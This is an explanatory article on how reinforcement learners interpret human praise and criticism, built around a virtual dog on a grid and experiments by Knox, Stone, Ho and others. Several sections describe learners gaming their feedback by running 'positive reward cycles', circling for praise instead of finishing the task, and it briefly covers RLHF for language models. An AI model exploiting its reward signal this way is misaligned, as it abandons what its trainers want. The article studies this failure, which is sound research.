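# Human Feedback to Reinforcement Learners as Teaching Rather Than Reward

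## Training an agent with praise and criticism

A person can train an agent, such as a computer program or a robot, by watching it act and responding with praise or criticism, which the agent uses to change its behaviour. The person needs no programming skill and never has to perform the task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) trace the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child.

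The trainer is a person who watches a machine, the learner, and responds with praise or criticism. This response is evaluative feedback, a positive or negative signal about something the learner has just done. It carries very little information because it doesn't tell or show the learner what to do. An instruction, by contrast, names the action to take next, and in a demonstration the trainer performs the task while the learner records it. Najar and Chetouani also describe corrective feedback, which comes after a mistake and includes the right action.

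Praise and criticism give a learner little information, and people teach with them mostly because judging a task is easier than doing it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert. Someone who could never fly it may still be able to see whether it is flying well. They add that a trainer will sometimes know that the learner did badly without knowing why, in which case it is easier to say "no" than to give advice.

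In Knox and Stone's set-up, the learner receives a description of its situation and chooses an action. Now and then the trainer responds by pressing a button, saying "yes" or "no", or doing anything else that a program can convert into a number. The learner gets no other reward. Most programs that learn by trial and error get a score from their environment, such as points in a game, but Knox and Stone leave this score out so that the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) frames the problem the same way. The trainer has a certain behaviour in mind and communicates it through numbers, and the learner's goal is to end up with that behaviour.

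### The dog, the path and the garden

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, built a task around a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and its house is in the top right corner. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the four tiles at the bottom right are a garden.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
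|---|---|---|---|
| Top | tile 3 (path) | tile 4 (path) | house |
| Middle | tile 2 (path) | garden | garden |
| Bottom | tile 1 (start) | garden | garden |

The trainer wants the dog to reach the house by going up twice and then right twice, without stepping in the garden. After each step the trainer moves a slider. In the longer study that followed, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) marked five points on the slider: a mild but uncomfortable shock, a scolding, doing nothing, praise, and a few treats. They coded these as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and told participants to treat the two halves of the scale as balanced. They chose a dog because people know dogs better than robots and are unlikely to credit a dog with the sophisticated thinking they would expect of a child.

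### States, policies and values

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from the numbers it receives after its actions. An example without the trainer shows how the field's terms work. Suppose a programmer has written the numbers into the grid: +1 for entering the house, −1 for entering any garden tile, and 0 for every other step.

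A state, written s, is the situation the learner is in. Here it is the tile the dog is on, such as tile 3. An action, written a, is something the learner can do in that state. Tile 3 is a corner, so the dog can only go right or down.

A policy, written π, is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, as in π(tile 3) = right. Even this small grid allows 2,592 different policies, the product of the number of moves open to the dog on each of the eight tiles outside the house. The target policy, π*, is the one the trainer wants the dog to learn, and its actions along the path are up, up, right, right. A policy can also be probabilistic, in which case π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A half-trained dog might have π(tile 4, right) = 0.5.

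The reward, r, is the number that follows an action and whose long-run total the learner tries to maximise. Stepping from tile 4 into the house gives r = 1. "Long-run total" needs a qualification, though, because most learners count later reward for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less, and the total (the "return") is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A dog that walks the path from tile 1 receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and then 1. The discounted value of that sequence at the start is 0.9³ = 0.729 with γ = 0.9, 0.125 with γ = 0.5, and 0 with γ = 0. A learner with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it considers only the immediate reward, so on tile 2 the dog would have no reason to prefer going up to going back down. Knox and Stone (2014) note in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that designers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a programmer supplies the reward.

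The value of a state, V(s), is the return the learner can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. For a dog that follows the target policy with γ = 0.9, V(tile 4) = 1, V(tile 3) = 0.9, V(tile 2) = 0.81 and V(tile 1) = 0.729. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a once and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the action lands it. Take the same dog on tile 4. Going right earns 1 and ends the walk, so Q(tile 4, right) = 1. Going left earns nothing now and puts the dog on tile 3, so Q(tile 4, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going down costs 1 and puts it on the centre tile. If its policy there is to step straight back up, the centre tile has a value of 0.9, and Q(tile 4, down) = −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19.

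One more quantity is needed, and it is the least familiar. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy achieves on average from the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the dog that always goes right from tile 4, going right has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. It is the best action available, but the dog already takes it every time. A second dog goes right half the time and down into the garden the other half, climbing back up whenever it lands there. Its good and bad outcomes cancel, so V(tile 4) = 0 and going right has an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1. The tile, the step and the reward are the same for both dogs, but the advantage differs because it compares the step with what each dog usually does.

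### What "+1" could mean

Now the trainer is back, and the learner no longer receives the programmer's numbers. When the dog steps up from tile 2 to tile 3, the trainer moves the slider all the way to the right, and the learner receives "+1". The designer has to decide how the learner should interpret this signal, and researchers have built systems on four different answers.

- The +1 is a reward to collect, like a biscuit, and the dog should act so as to gather as much of it as possible over time.
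- The +1 is a message about the target policy, from which the dog can infer that the trainer wants it to go up from tile 2.
- The +1 is a judgement of the action, a score in which the trainer has already allowed for the consequences, so the dog should take whichever step it expects to score highest.
- The +1 is a comment on progress: the step was better than what the dog has been doing from tile 2.

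In 2015, Ho and colleagues illustrated the difference between a reward and a message with a toddler who gets a sticker for using the toilet for the first time. Her parents may reason that she loves stickers and will want to earn another. Or they may reason that she knows stickers are given for a reason, so she will work out that the toilet is the right place to go. The parents give the same sticker in both cases but assume a different kind of learner.

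A message and a judgement are harder to tell apart, since both concern whether the step was right. A learner that looks for a message treats the number as evidence about which of the 2,592 policies the trainer has in mind. If the trainer never errs, a +1 for going right from tile 3 eliminates the half in which the dog goes down from there. A trainer who does err provides weaker evidence, and the learner can allow for that. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the trainer answers only "right" or "wrong", and the learner weighs the answers by a consistency level, which is the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct. A learner that looks for a judgement learns to predict the number itself, without inferring a policy behind it. TAMER, the system in Knox and Stone's 2009 paper, takes this approach. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive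 trainer can think through the long-term effects of a step before pressing the button, so the learner does not need to add up future numbers.

Treating the +1 as a comment on progress means treating it as an advantage, which was +1 for the wavering dog and 0 for the reliable one. MacGlashan and colleagues built their learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that alter the reward during learning, also favours representing human feedback as an advantage, but it relies on MacGlashan and colleagues' 2017 paper rather than a new experiment.

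### When the answers agree and when they part

For some tasks, it makes no difference how the learner interprets feedback. Suppose it has to press one of two levers, once, and the trainer gives +1 for the left lever and −1 for the right. A learner that collects rewards will press left to get the +1, and one that treats feedback as a message will conclude that the trainer wants left. A learner that predicts scores will predict a higher score for left, and one that compares results with its own average will shift towards left because left did better. All four end up pressing the same lever, so an observer could not tell them apart. Ho and colleagues make this point in their 2019 paper about rewards and messages, where they say that behaviour in a single choice cannot reveal whether the trainer is offering an incentive or sending a signal.

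The two readings also agree when γ = 0, as the 2015 analysis by Ho and colleagues shows. The second term in the formula for the value of an action then vanishes, leaving Q(s, a) = r. The value of each step is just the signal on that step, so the walk to the house becomes four separate choices. On this grid, a myopic learner that collects rewards behaves just like one that treats the signals as messages. The two can differ only if the learner gives weight to future feedback.

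When a learner takes later rewards into account, each step also matters because it changes what praise the learner can get next. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each correct step along the path, −1 for each step into the garden and nothing otherwise, and the dog is on tile 4, next to the door. A learner that treats praise as a message goes into the house, because it takes the +1 to mean that the trainer wants it to go right. A learner that predicts scores also goes in, since no other step from tile 4 scores as high. But the praise stops in the house. A dog that collects rewards, and gives enough weight to later ones, gets more by stepping back to tile 3 and earning +1 each time it returns to tile 4, so it never goes into the house. Researchers call this loop a positive reward cycle.

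Treating feedback as a comment on progress differs from the other readings when the trainer's responses change. Suppose she praises the dog lavishly when it first enters the house but barely acknowledges it a week later, although the step is just as correct as before. A learner that collects rewards now assigns the house a lower value, and a learner that predicts scores has to lower its estimate for a step that is still right. For a learner that takes the signal as an advantage, the weaker praise is correct, because the advantage of a step that the dog always takes is zero.

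In 2014, Knox and Stone distinguished between a task objective and a learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants, here to get the dog into the house, and the learner does not know it. The designer gives the learner its learning objective, such as collecting as much feedback as possible. A learner can do very well on the learning objective and still fail the task, as the dog does when it paces the path and never goes in. The designer cannot choose what the trainer wants or how she presses the button, but can choose the learning objective, and with it the meaning of "+1".

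### From a chat room to language models

In 2000 a program called Cobot began to take unprompted actions in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users met and talked in shared rooms. Cobot could take nine actions, including changing the subject, introducing two users to each other and staying silent. Users could type the verbs "reward" and "punish" at it, and a hug or a spanking also counted, with less weight. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) report in *Cobot* that over five months the program took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one signal for every twenty actions.

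Isbell and colleagues treated the signals as rewards, and the average reward, the usual measure of success, went down. Cobot had nonetheless learned behaviour that matched the preferences of users who had shown clear ones. The researchers explained the decline by suggesting that some users grew bored and that satisfied users tended to stop sending feedback. If they are right, a contented user's silence looks the same in the data as an indifferent user's, and a falling total is weak evidence of how well the learner is doing.

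Most human feedback now goes to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. In the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a model that estimates a reward, and the language model then learns to score well on the estimate. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes that pairwise choices are now so common that many people take the "feedback" in the name to mean "preferences". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026) still described the procedure as relying on people to compare or rate outputs, and noted that this is hard for non-experts when the output is software. People mostly no longer give feedback with a button or slider, but their judgements are still turned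 into a number that the learner tries to maximise.

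## Feedback as a reward to be maximised

The simplest way to use a trainer's numerical feedback is to substitute it for the programmer's reward and run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Ho and colleagues formalised this approach in 2015. A feedback function f assigns a number f(s, a, s′) to every step, and the learner uses that number in place of r when it computes Q(s, a). The learner settles on the policy that picks the action with the highest Q in every state, so V(s′) is the most feedback it can still collect from s′ onwards. The definition doesn't specify whether the learner finds this policy by planning ahead or by trial and error.

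The target policy is not part of this definition. The dog learns what the trainer wants only if walking to the house also earns it the most praise, and under one sensible way of giving feedback it doesn't.

### A loop beside the door

Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The four steps along the path to the house are correct. Going back along the path or stepping into the garden is wrong. Stepping from the garden onto the path is correct, because she wants the dog out of the garden.

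This trainer has already dealt with the dog that paced between tiles 3 and 4 to collect praise. Stepping back now costs 1 and returning earns 1, and since the punishment comes first, pacing is a losing habit for any learner that discounts at all. But she has left another loop open. It starts on tile 4, next to the house:

| Move | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Down from tile 4 into the centre of the garden | −1 |
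| Left to tile 2 | +1 |
| Up to tile 3 | +1 |
| Right to tile 4 | +1 |

The dog ends where it started and is 2 better off. Going into the house earns 1 and ends the episode, meaning the run of steps from start to finish, so no more feedback follows. If the dog does one lap first and then goes in, its discounted total is −1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. The lap is worth doing when that exceeds 1, which is the same as

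γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ > 2

The left side is 1.77 at γ = 0.7 and 2.05 at γ = 0.75, crossing 2 at about 0.74. Above that value, the dog does the lap. It is then back on tile 4 with the same choice, so it does another lap and never goes in. Looping for ever is worth (−1 + γ + γ² + γ³) / (1 − γ⁴), which grows quickly as the learner becomes more far-sighted.

| Discount factor | Loop for ever | Go into the house |
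|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.61 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.18 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 49.2 | 1 |

At γ = 1 the loop has no finite value at all, because the dog adds 2 on every lap without end.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem and were the first to connect it to human trainers. Their example was a loop with an average reward of 0.5 per step, the same as the dog's loop.

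### What the trainer can do about it

A bigger prize at the door is a poor remedy. The prize has to exceed 4.18 at γ = 0.9 and 49 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 no prize is large enough, since the dog can always do more laps first.

The trainer can fix this by giving less praise along the way and keeping the full +1 for entering the house. If each correct step before the door earns only a third of a point, the praise for the three good steps of the lap just cancels the penalty for the bad one, and the lap never beats going straight in, whatever the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, praise of about 0.55 or less per step is small enough.

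She can instead leave the praise unchanged and give a larger punishment for the garden. A punishment of 3 is enough to cancel the three praises that follow it, again for every discount factor, and at γ = 0.9 about 2.1 is enough. If her slider stops at −1, she can get the same effect by giving −1 for the garden and a third of a point for every correct step, including the last, because multiplying all the feedback by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

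Avoiding loops that give the learner a net positive reward is easy enough on nine tiles. Elsewhere, the trainer would have to know the learner's discount factor, find every loop in the environment and keep each one from giving a net positive reward, all while watching and pressing a button. Knox and Stone suspected that feedback that creates no such loops might be "severely unnatural" for people to give.

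### Which added rewards are safe

Programmers had the same problem before anyone attributed it to human trainers. When the reward for a task comes rarely, a programmer may add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a famous failure of this method. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Riding in a circle earns a net reward whenever the bicycle gains more by riding towards the goal than it loses by riding away from it.

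Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each step from s to s′ the quantity

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An addition of this form leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. For any other form of addition, there is some environment and some original reward for which the addition changes which policy is best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the additions must sum to zero around any loop. Potential is like height on a hillside, where a walker who returns to the same spot has climbed as much as she has descended.

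The proof that such additions do no harm takes one line. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

and every term cancels with a neighbour except −Φ(s₀). (This needs γ below 1 or a path that ends, with a potential of 0 at the end.) All that remains depends on where the learner started and on nothing it did afterwards, so the additions cannot favour one policy over another.

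The dog's grid shows where the trainer departed from this rule. Suppose the potential of a tile is minus the number of steps from there to the house. It is then 0 at the house, −1 on tile 4, −2 on tile 3, −3 on tile 2, −4 on tile 1 and −2 in the centre of the garden. Without discounting, every step towards the house adds 1 and every step away subtracts 1. The trainer gave exactly these rewards along the path. Round the loop, the potential yields −1, −1, +1, +1, which sums to 0, but she gave −1, +1, +1, +1, which sums to 2. The whole difference comes from the step from the garden to tile 2, where she praised the dog for leaving the garden although it moved further from the house.

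With γ = 0.9, the additions on the four steps become −0.8, −0.7, +1.2 and +1.1. If the learner repeats these steps forever, the discounted additions sum to exactly 1, the same as the addition for going into the house. The programmer's original reward therefore determines which option is better, as it should.

That tie also limits how a trainer can use the theorem. Ng and colleagues assumed an original reward that already defined the task. Knox and Stone's set-up has no such reward, so feedback that consisted purely of potential differences would leave all policies tied and teach the dog nothing. The trainer's feedback therefore has to define the task as well as give hints, and there is no other reward to correct its errors.

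### People lean towards praise

The learner is more likely to gain reward from a loop if trainers praise freely, and most of them do. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the learner was at its worst. Over whole sessions, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone also checked their own records of 27 people who had trained a program to play Tetris and 19 who had trained a simulated car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines in a game praised more than they criticised.

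These trainers all taught short-sighted learners, for which generous praise does little damage. Trainers favour praise less when it backfires, as the next experiments showed.

### Which discount factors let the learner finish

Knox and Stone ran two tests of their suspicion in 2012. Both treated TAMER's predictions of the trainer's feedback as reward.

The first test used feedback from the 19 people who had trained the car, which has to drive back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Knox and Stone froze the 19 models of that feedback and had a new learner practise on each for 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps, at each of 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 learners ended with the worst possible score, never reaching the top, and at γ = 0.99 the same happened to 18. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.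 Performance at γ = 1 was good early on and then collapsed, so the learners got worse at the task as they got better at their objective. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and all five were repeating loops of movement.

A reasonable objection to this design is that the 19 people had been training a myopic car and may well have adapted to it, praising the last move because the car responded only to that. So for the second test Knox and Stone let people train the far-sighted learner directly.

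They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to teach a cartoon robot "to find the water as fast as possible". The robot moved through a maze of 30 squares, one step every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Participants had one key for reward and another for punishment, which the program recorded as +1 and −1. They randomly assigned each participant to a learner with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The robot recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so its policy was always close to the best one for the feedback it had received, and any failure could be attributed to the objective.

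After Knox and Stone removed unusable sessions, 42 trainers remained, between 7 and 10 for each discount factor. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Robots with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), while the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance (p = 0.4444). The downward trend is clear, but the groups are too small to identify the exact discount factor at which training starts to fail.

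Knox and Stone also searched the maze for loops, which are routes that return to their start with a net positive reward, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created one. The trainers who avoided loops all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment.

Overall, two thirds of the trainers gave more praise than punishment, including everyone with a myopic robot. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, however, most gave more punishment. Some trainers had evidently noticed what the robot responded to. One, whose robot had γ = 0.9, wrote afterwards that the reward key got little response and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

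A learner that turned all feedback into punishments would escape the loops, because the only way to stop the punishment would be to end the episode. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a success. If the maze has a pit that also ends the episode and is nearer than the goal, the learner will head for the pit.

### A goal that leads back to the start

The safe setting in these experiments was γ = 0, but it has drawbacks. A myopic learner has little information about parts of the maze where it has never received feedback, so the trainer has to micromanage it. A far-sighted learner could in principle learn from something as sparse as a reward at the goal, find routes the trainer never thought of, and adapt when someone blocks the usual one. Success at γ = 0 also doesn't support the reward reading in particular, because maximising reward is then the same as choosing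 the action with the highest predicted score. Knox and Stone themselves wrote in 2012 that if γ = 0 turned out to be best, "human reward" might need another name.

The learner can still value future feedback if the task continues after it reaches the goal. In an episodic task, the run ends at the goal and nothing later counts towards the learner's total, so a learner that receives mostly praise loses future reward by finishing. In a continuing task, the goal returns the learner to the start and feedback keeps accumulating, which removes that loss.

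If entering the house on the dog's grid puts the dog back on tile 1, the target policy receives +1 on every step forever. Its return is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, while the garden loop's is still 4.18. Since +1 is the most the trainer ever gives, no other policy can do better than the target at any discount factor below 1.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy in a continuing task, since every policy gains equally. A trainer whose feedback is half a point too high at every step therefore does no harm to a continuing learner that plans well. In an episodic task, a positive constant rewards the learner for prolonging the episode.

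In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this one change and more people (107 after exclusions). For discount factors below 1, they no longer detected any effect of the discount factor on performance. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 steps. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted learner by human feedback, though they limit the claim to learners with fairly long time steps.

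Knox and Stone then tested whether the successful robots had learned more than the route. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten starting squares off the shortest path. When the usual path was blocked near the end, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower settings. Foresight was supposed to bring these benefits, though fewer than half of the best group got round the obstacle. Knox and Stone acknowledge that robots with different discount factors may also have visited different parts of the maze during training, which could explain some of the gap in the test with unfamiliar starting squares.

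Most real problems have far too many states to update them all, so learning algorithms concentrate on the ones near the learner. Knox and Stone gave a second robot a planner of this kind, with γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the robot that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' bias towards praise is again the cause. Squares the planner has never updated keep their initial value of 0, while praise gives the visited squares positive values, so the robot stays where it is. Since it never gets near the water, the trainer has no chance to praise it there.

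Knox and Stone also added a pit to the maze. In the episodic version, the robot with the weaker planner then reached the water ten times more often than the one with the nearly perfect planner (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to discover the profitable loops, and remark that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it." A designer who treats feedback as reward and tests only a learner with limited planning may therefore get a reassuring result that disappears when the learner plans better.

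In the 2014 article they advised using a myopic learner for practical applications, and presenting tasks as continuing in research that aims at far-sighted learners. In a complex domain, presenting the task as continuing was not enough. When they reran the car experiment that way, performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 up, but it still fell as the factor rose past 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

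### Cobot and the prosthetic arm

However, some earlier systems that treated human feedback as reward had worked, including Cobot. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) also used human feedback as reward, in this case to train an artificial arm. Its discount factor was 0.99, the setting at which 18 of the 19 cars failed.

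The wearer of a myoelectric prosthesis controls it through the electrical signals of their muscles. Pilarski and colleagues recorded these signals from the arm of one able-bodied person, who alternately reached out, relaxed and pulled back. The recordings drove a simulated arm with a wrist and an elbow, and the learner had to set the speed of both joints so that the arm took up the matching posture. A person watched the arm on screen, with the correct posture overlaid, and pressed a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Without a key press, the reward was essentially 0. The learner trained on each joint separately and then on both together. Training lasted 300,000 time steps but took less than ten minutes of the person's time. Afterwards the arm stayed on target for most of the evaluation, both on the training signals and on a recording from a different day.

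The evidence is thin, with one subject and no physical arm, but the result is genuine, and the 5-millisecond time step explains much of it. Knox and Stone pointed out that at that rate a reward one second away counts for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its full value. Their maze robot took 0.8 seconds per step, or 160 of the arm's steps, so the arm's discount factor per maze step was 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 0.2, well inside the range where the robots succeeded. A learner that looks barely a second ahead gains little from a loop that brings reward later than that.

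The task also helped, because it had no goal that would end the praise once the arm reached it. The arm had to hold a posture for as long as the muscle signals called for it, so an arm that stayed still in the right posture to keep collecting praise was doing what the trainer wanted. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, later extended the method to a person who controls the robot and gives it feedback at the same time.

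Cobot had both advantages too. Isbell told Knox and Stone that its discount factor was 0.7, which on the dog's grid would be just below the value at which looping becomes worthwhile. LambdaMOO was also an ongoing world, which hundreds of users frequented according to *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006). A conversation there had no final state for Cobot to avoid. If users kept rewarding it for changing the subject, it could collect more reward by continuing to do so, which was also what they had asked for.

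## Whether people give feedback as an incentive or as a message

Most of the trainers in Knox and Stone's maze created loops that a learner could repeat for a net gain in reward. Teaching people to give rewards that a far-sighted learner can safely maximise makes sense only if they mean their feedback as an incentive. Ho and colleagues designed their 2019 experiments to find out whether people do.

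Their two hypotheses are that people give a "+1" as a reward or that they give it as a message. They call the first "evaluative feedback as reinforcement", an idea with a long history in psychology. If animals and people repeat what is rewarded, then teaching means rewarding the right behavior, and classic accounts of how parents bring up children drew on this view. They call the second "evaluative feedback as communication".

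Both kinds of trainer say "good dog" when the dog goes up from tile 2. They should part ways over positive reward cycles, and the test rests on that difference. The argument has five steps:

1. A trainer who uses feedback as an incentive chooses it so that a reward-maximising learner will adopt the target policy.
2. Such a learner will not adopt the target policy if some loop pays better.
3. The trainer will therefore avoid such loops, or break them once the learner starts to exploit them.
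4. A trainer who uses feedback as a message has no reason to avoid them, because a learner that reads messages doesn't add up the praise.
5. So if people create such loops and leave them in place, they are probably sending messages.

Step 2 is a theorem with a short proof. For the proof, Ho and colleagues define a positive reward cycle as a route that returns to an earlier state, departs from the target policy somewhere and earns more discounted reward than the target policy does. A reward-maximising learner prefers such a route by definition. Elsewhere they use the looser definition, a loop with a net positive total. Such a loop can be harmless, as the garden loop was for a dog with γ = 0.7, so counting these loops can overstate the trouble they cause.

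Step 3 assumes that the trainer will foresee the loop, or at least recognise it when the dog starts to run round it.

### A learner that treats praise as evidence

Step 4 needs a learner that reads messages, and Ho and colleagues specified one, the action-signalling learner. It begins with a probability for every policy the trainer might have in mind and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

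P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here h is the history of states, actions and feedback so far, and f is a single piece of feedback. P(π*) is the prior, the learner's belief before any feedback arrives. Each later factor expresses how likely the trainer would be to give that feedback if π* were her target policy. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. Then, for each action on each tile, it sums the probabilities of all the policies that choose that action there. On each tile it takes the action with the highest sum.

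The likelihood of a piece of feedback depends on whether the action was the one π* prescribes:

- if it was, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + e^(−βf))
- if it was not, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + e^(βf))

The parameter β controls how reliably feedback distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones, and Ho and colleagues set it to 2. The first expression divided by the second is e^(βf), the factor by which one piece of feedback multiplies the odds that the step was correct.

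| Feedback | f | Odds that the step was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | −1 | divided by 7.4 |
| Scolding | −0.5 | divided by 2.7 |
| Nothing | 0 | unchanged |
| Praise | 0.5 | multiplied by 2.7 |
| Treats | 1 | multiplied by 7.4 |

Suppose all 2,592 policies start out equally likely. On tile 4 the dog can go right, left or down, so each action has a one-third probability of being correct. If the trainer gives treats for going right, the probability that right is correct rises to 7.4 / (7.4 + 1 + 1), or 0.79. A scolding for going left then raises it to 0.84. Praise on tile 3 changes none of these probabilities, because under this prior, feedback on one tile is no evidence about another. However often the trainer praises the dog for going right from tile 3, the dog has no reason to return there for more praise.

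Ho's earlier thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, gave the learner a less forgiving rule, which assumed that a trainer never punishes a correct step and never rewards an incorrect one. A single mistake by the trainer then gives the true target policy a probability of zero, which no later feedback can raise. Under the 2019 rule, later feedback can outweigh a mistake. Both versions assume, without explaining why, that the learner does what the trainer wants once it has worked that out.

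### Feedback on single steps

In Experiment 1a each participant judged 24 moves, one for every action on every tile. Ho and colleagues told participants that each move came from a different dog in a school of 24, and gave each dog its own colour, so that nobody would treat one move as following from another. Thirty-nine people from Amazon Mechanical Turk provided usable data. Afterwards they answered questions about the dogs' preferences, such as whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises, or nothing.

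With these answers, Ho and colleagues could look for loops without assuming how bad a scolding is or how far ahead a dog looks. They counted a loop if a participant gave positive feedback for both steps of a walk back and forth on the path. For longer loops through the garden, they checked whether the participant's own answers implied that a dog would find the whole sequence worthwhile. By these criteria, 36 of the 39 participants created at least one loop.

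A numerical test, closer to the strict definition, gave almost the same result. For each person's feedback, Ho and colleagues computed the reward-maximising policy at γ = 0.99 and traced the dog's path under it. In 38 of 39 cases the dog returned to a tile it had already visited.

They had also chosen one loop in advance. Its steps are up, up, right, down, down and left, which take the dog along the path, through the garden and back to the start. A trainer who gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one gives a total of +2 over the loop, since leaving the garden counts as correct. The participants' average was +1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61).

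The loops also did not need a general surplus of praise like the one Knox and Stone had recorded. Feedback averaged −0.03 across all moves, which is indistinguishable from zero. People whose feedback is balanced overall can still reward the steps that make up a loop.

Ho and colleagues then grouped the participants by how similar their feedback was. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, which is action-signalling. Sixteen rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. Neither hypothesis predicts this pattern, which Ho and colleagues call state-training. The remaining eight fell into small, mixed groups. In an earlier analysis, published in 2015, they measured similarity differently and found groups of 17, 17 and 5, so the boundaries between the types are not firm. In that analysis,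 only one participant's feedback looked like incentives for a reward-maximising learner.

Most of the state-trainers had understood the task. Eleven of the sixteen mentioned the house when Ho and colleagues asked them beforehand what the dog should learn. Their feedback creates even simpler loops than action-signalling does, since a dog can earn praise by walking back and forth along the path. But the communication hypothesis also has trouble explaining this feedback. A trainer who gives +1 for going up from tile 2 and +1 for going back down tells an action-signalling learner that both are equally likely to be right. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching an easier lesson first, such as "stay on the path", or may have assumed that the dog already distinguishes path from garden. Either would be a message, but the action-signalling learner cannot interpret it correctly.

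Experiment 1a put physical and verbal feedback on one slider, which could have muddied the result, since an electric shock is a standard laboratory reinforcer and "good dog" is a remark. In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. On the physical scale 36 people created a loop, and on the verbal scale 35 did. Groups of 40 could conceal a modest difference, but a purely physical scale clearly did not lead people to use feedback as an incentive.

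### A dog that improves on schedule

A trainer who uses feedback as an incentive might praise every step at first and withdraw the praise once the dog knows the way, in which case the loops would disappear. To test this, Experiment 2a had 37 people train one dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a script and ignored all feedback, though no participant rated it as completely unresponsive. It improved until it walked the path perfectly on days 6 and 7, and on day 8 it walked the six-step loop.

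By then the loop earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people still gave the loop a positive total. Rewards for the correct steps leading to the door had fallen by about 0.03 a day but were still about 0.65.

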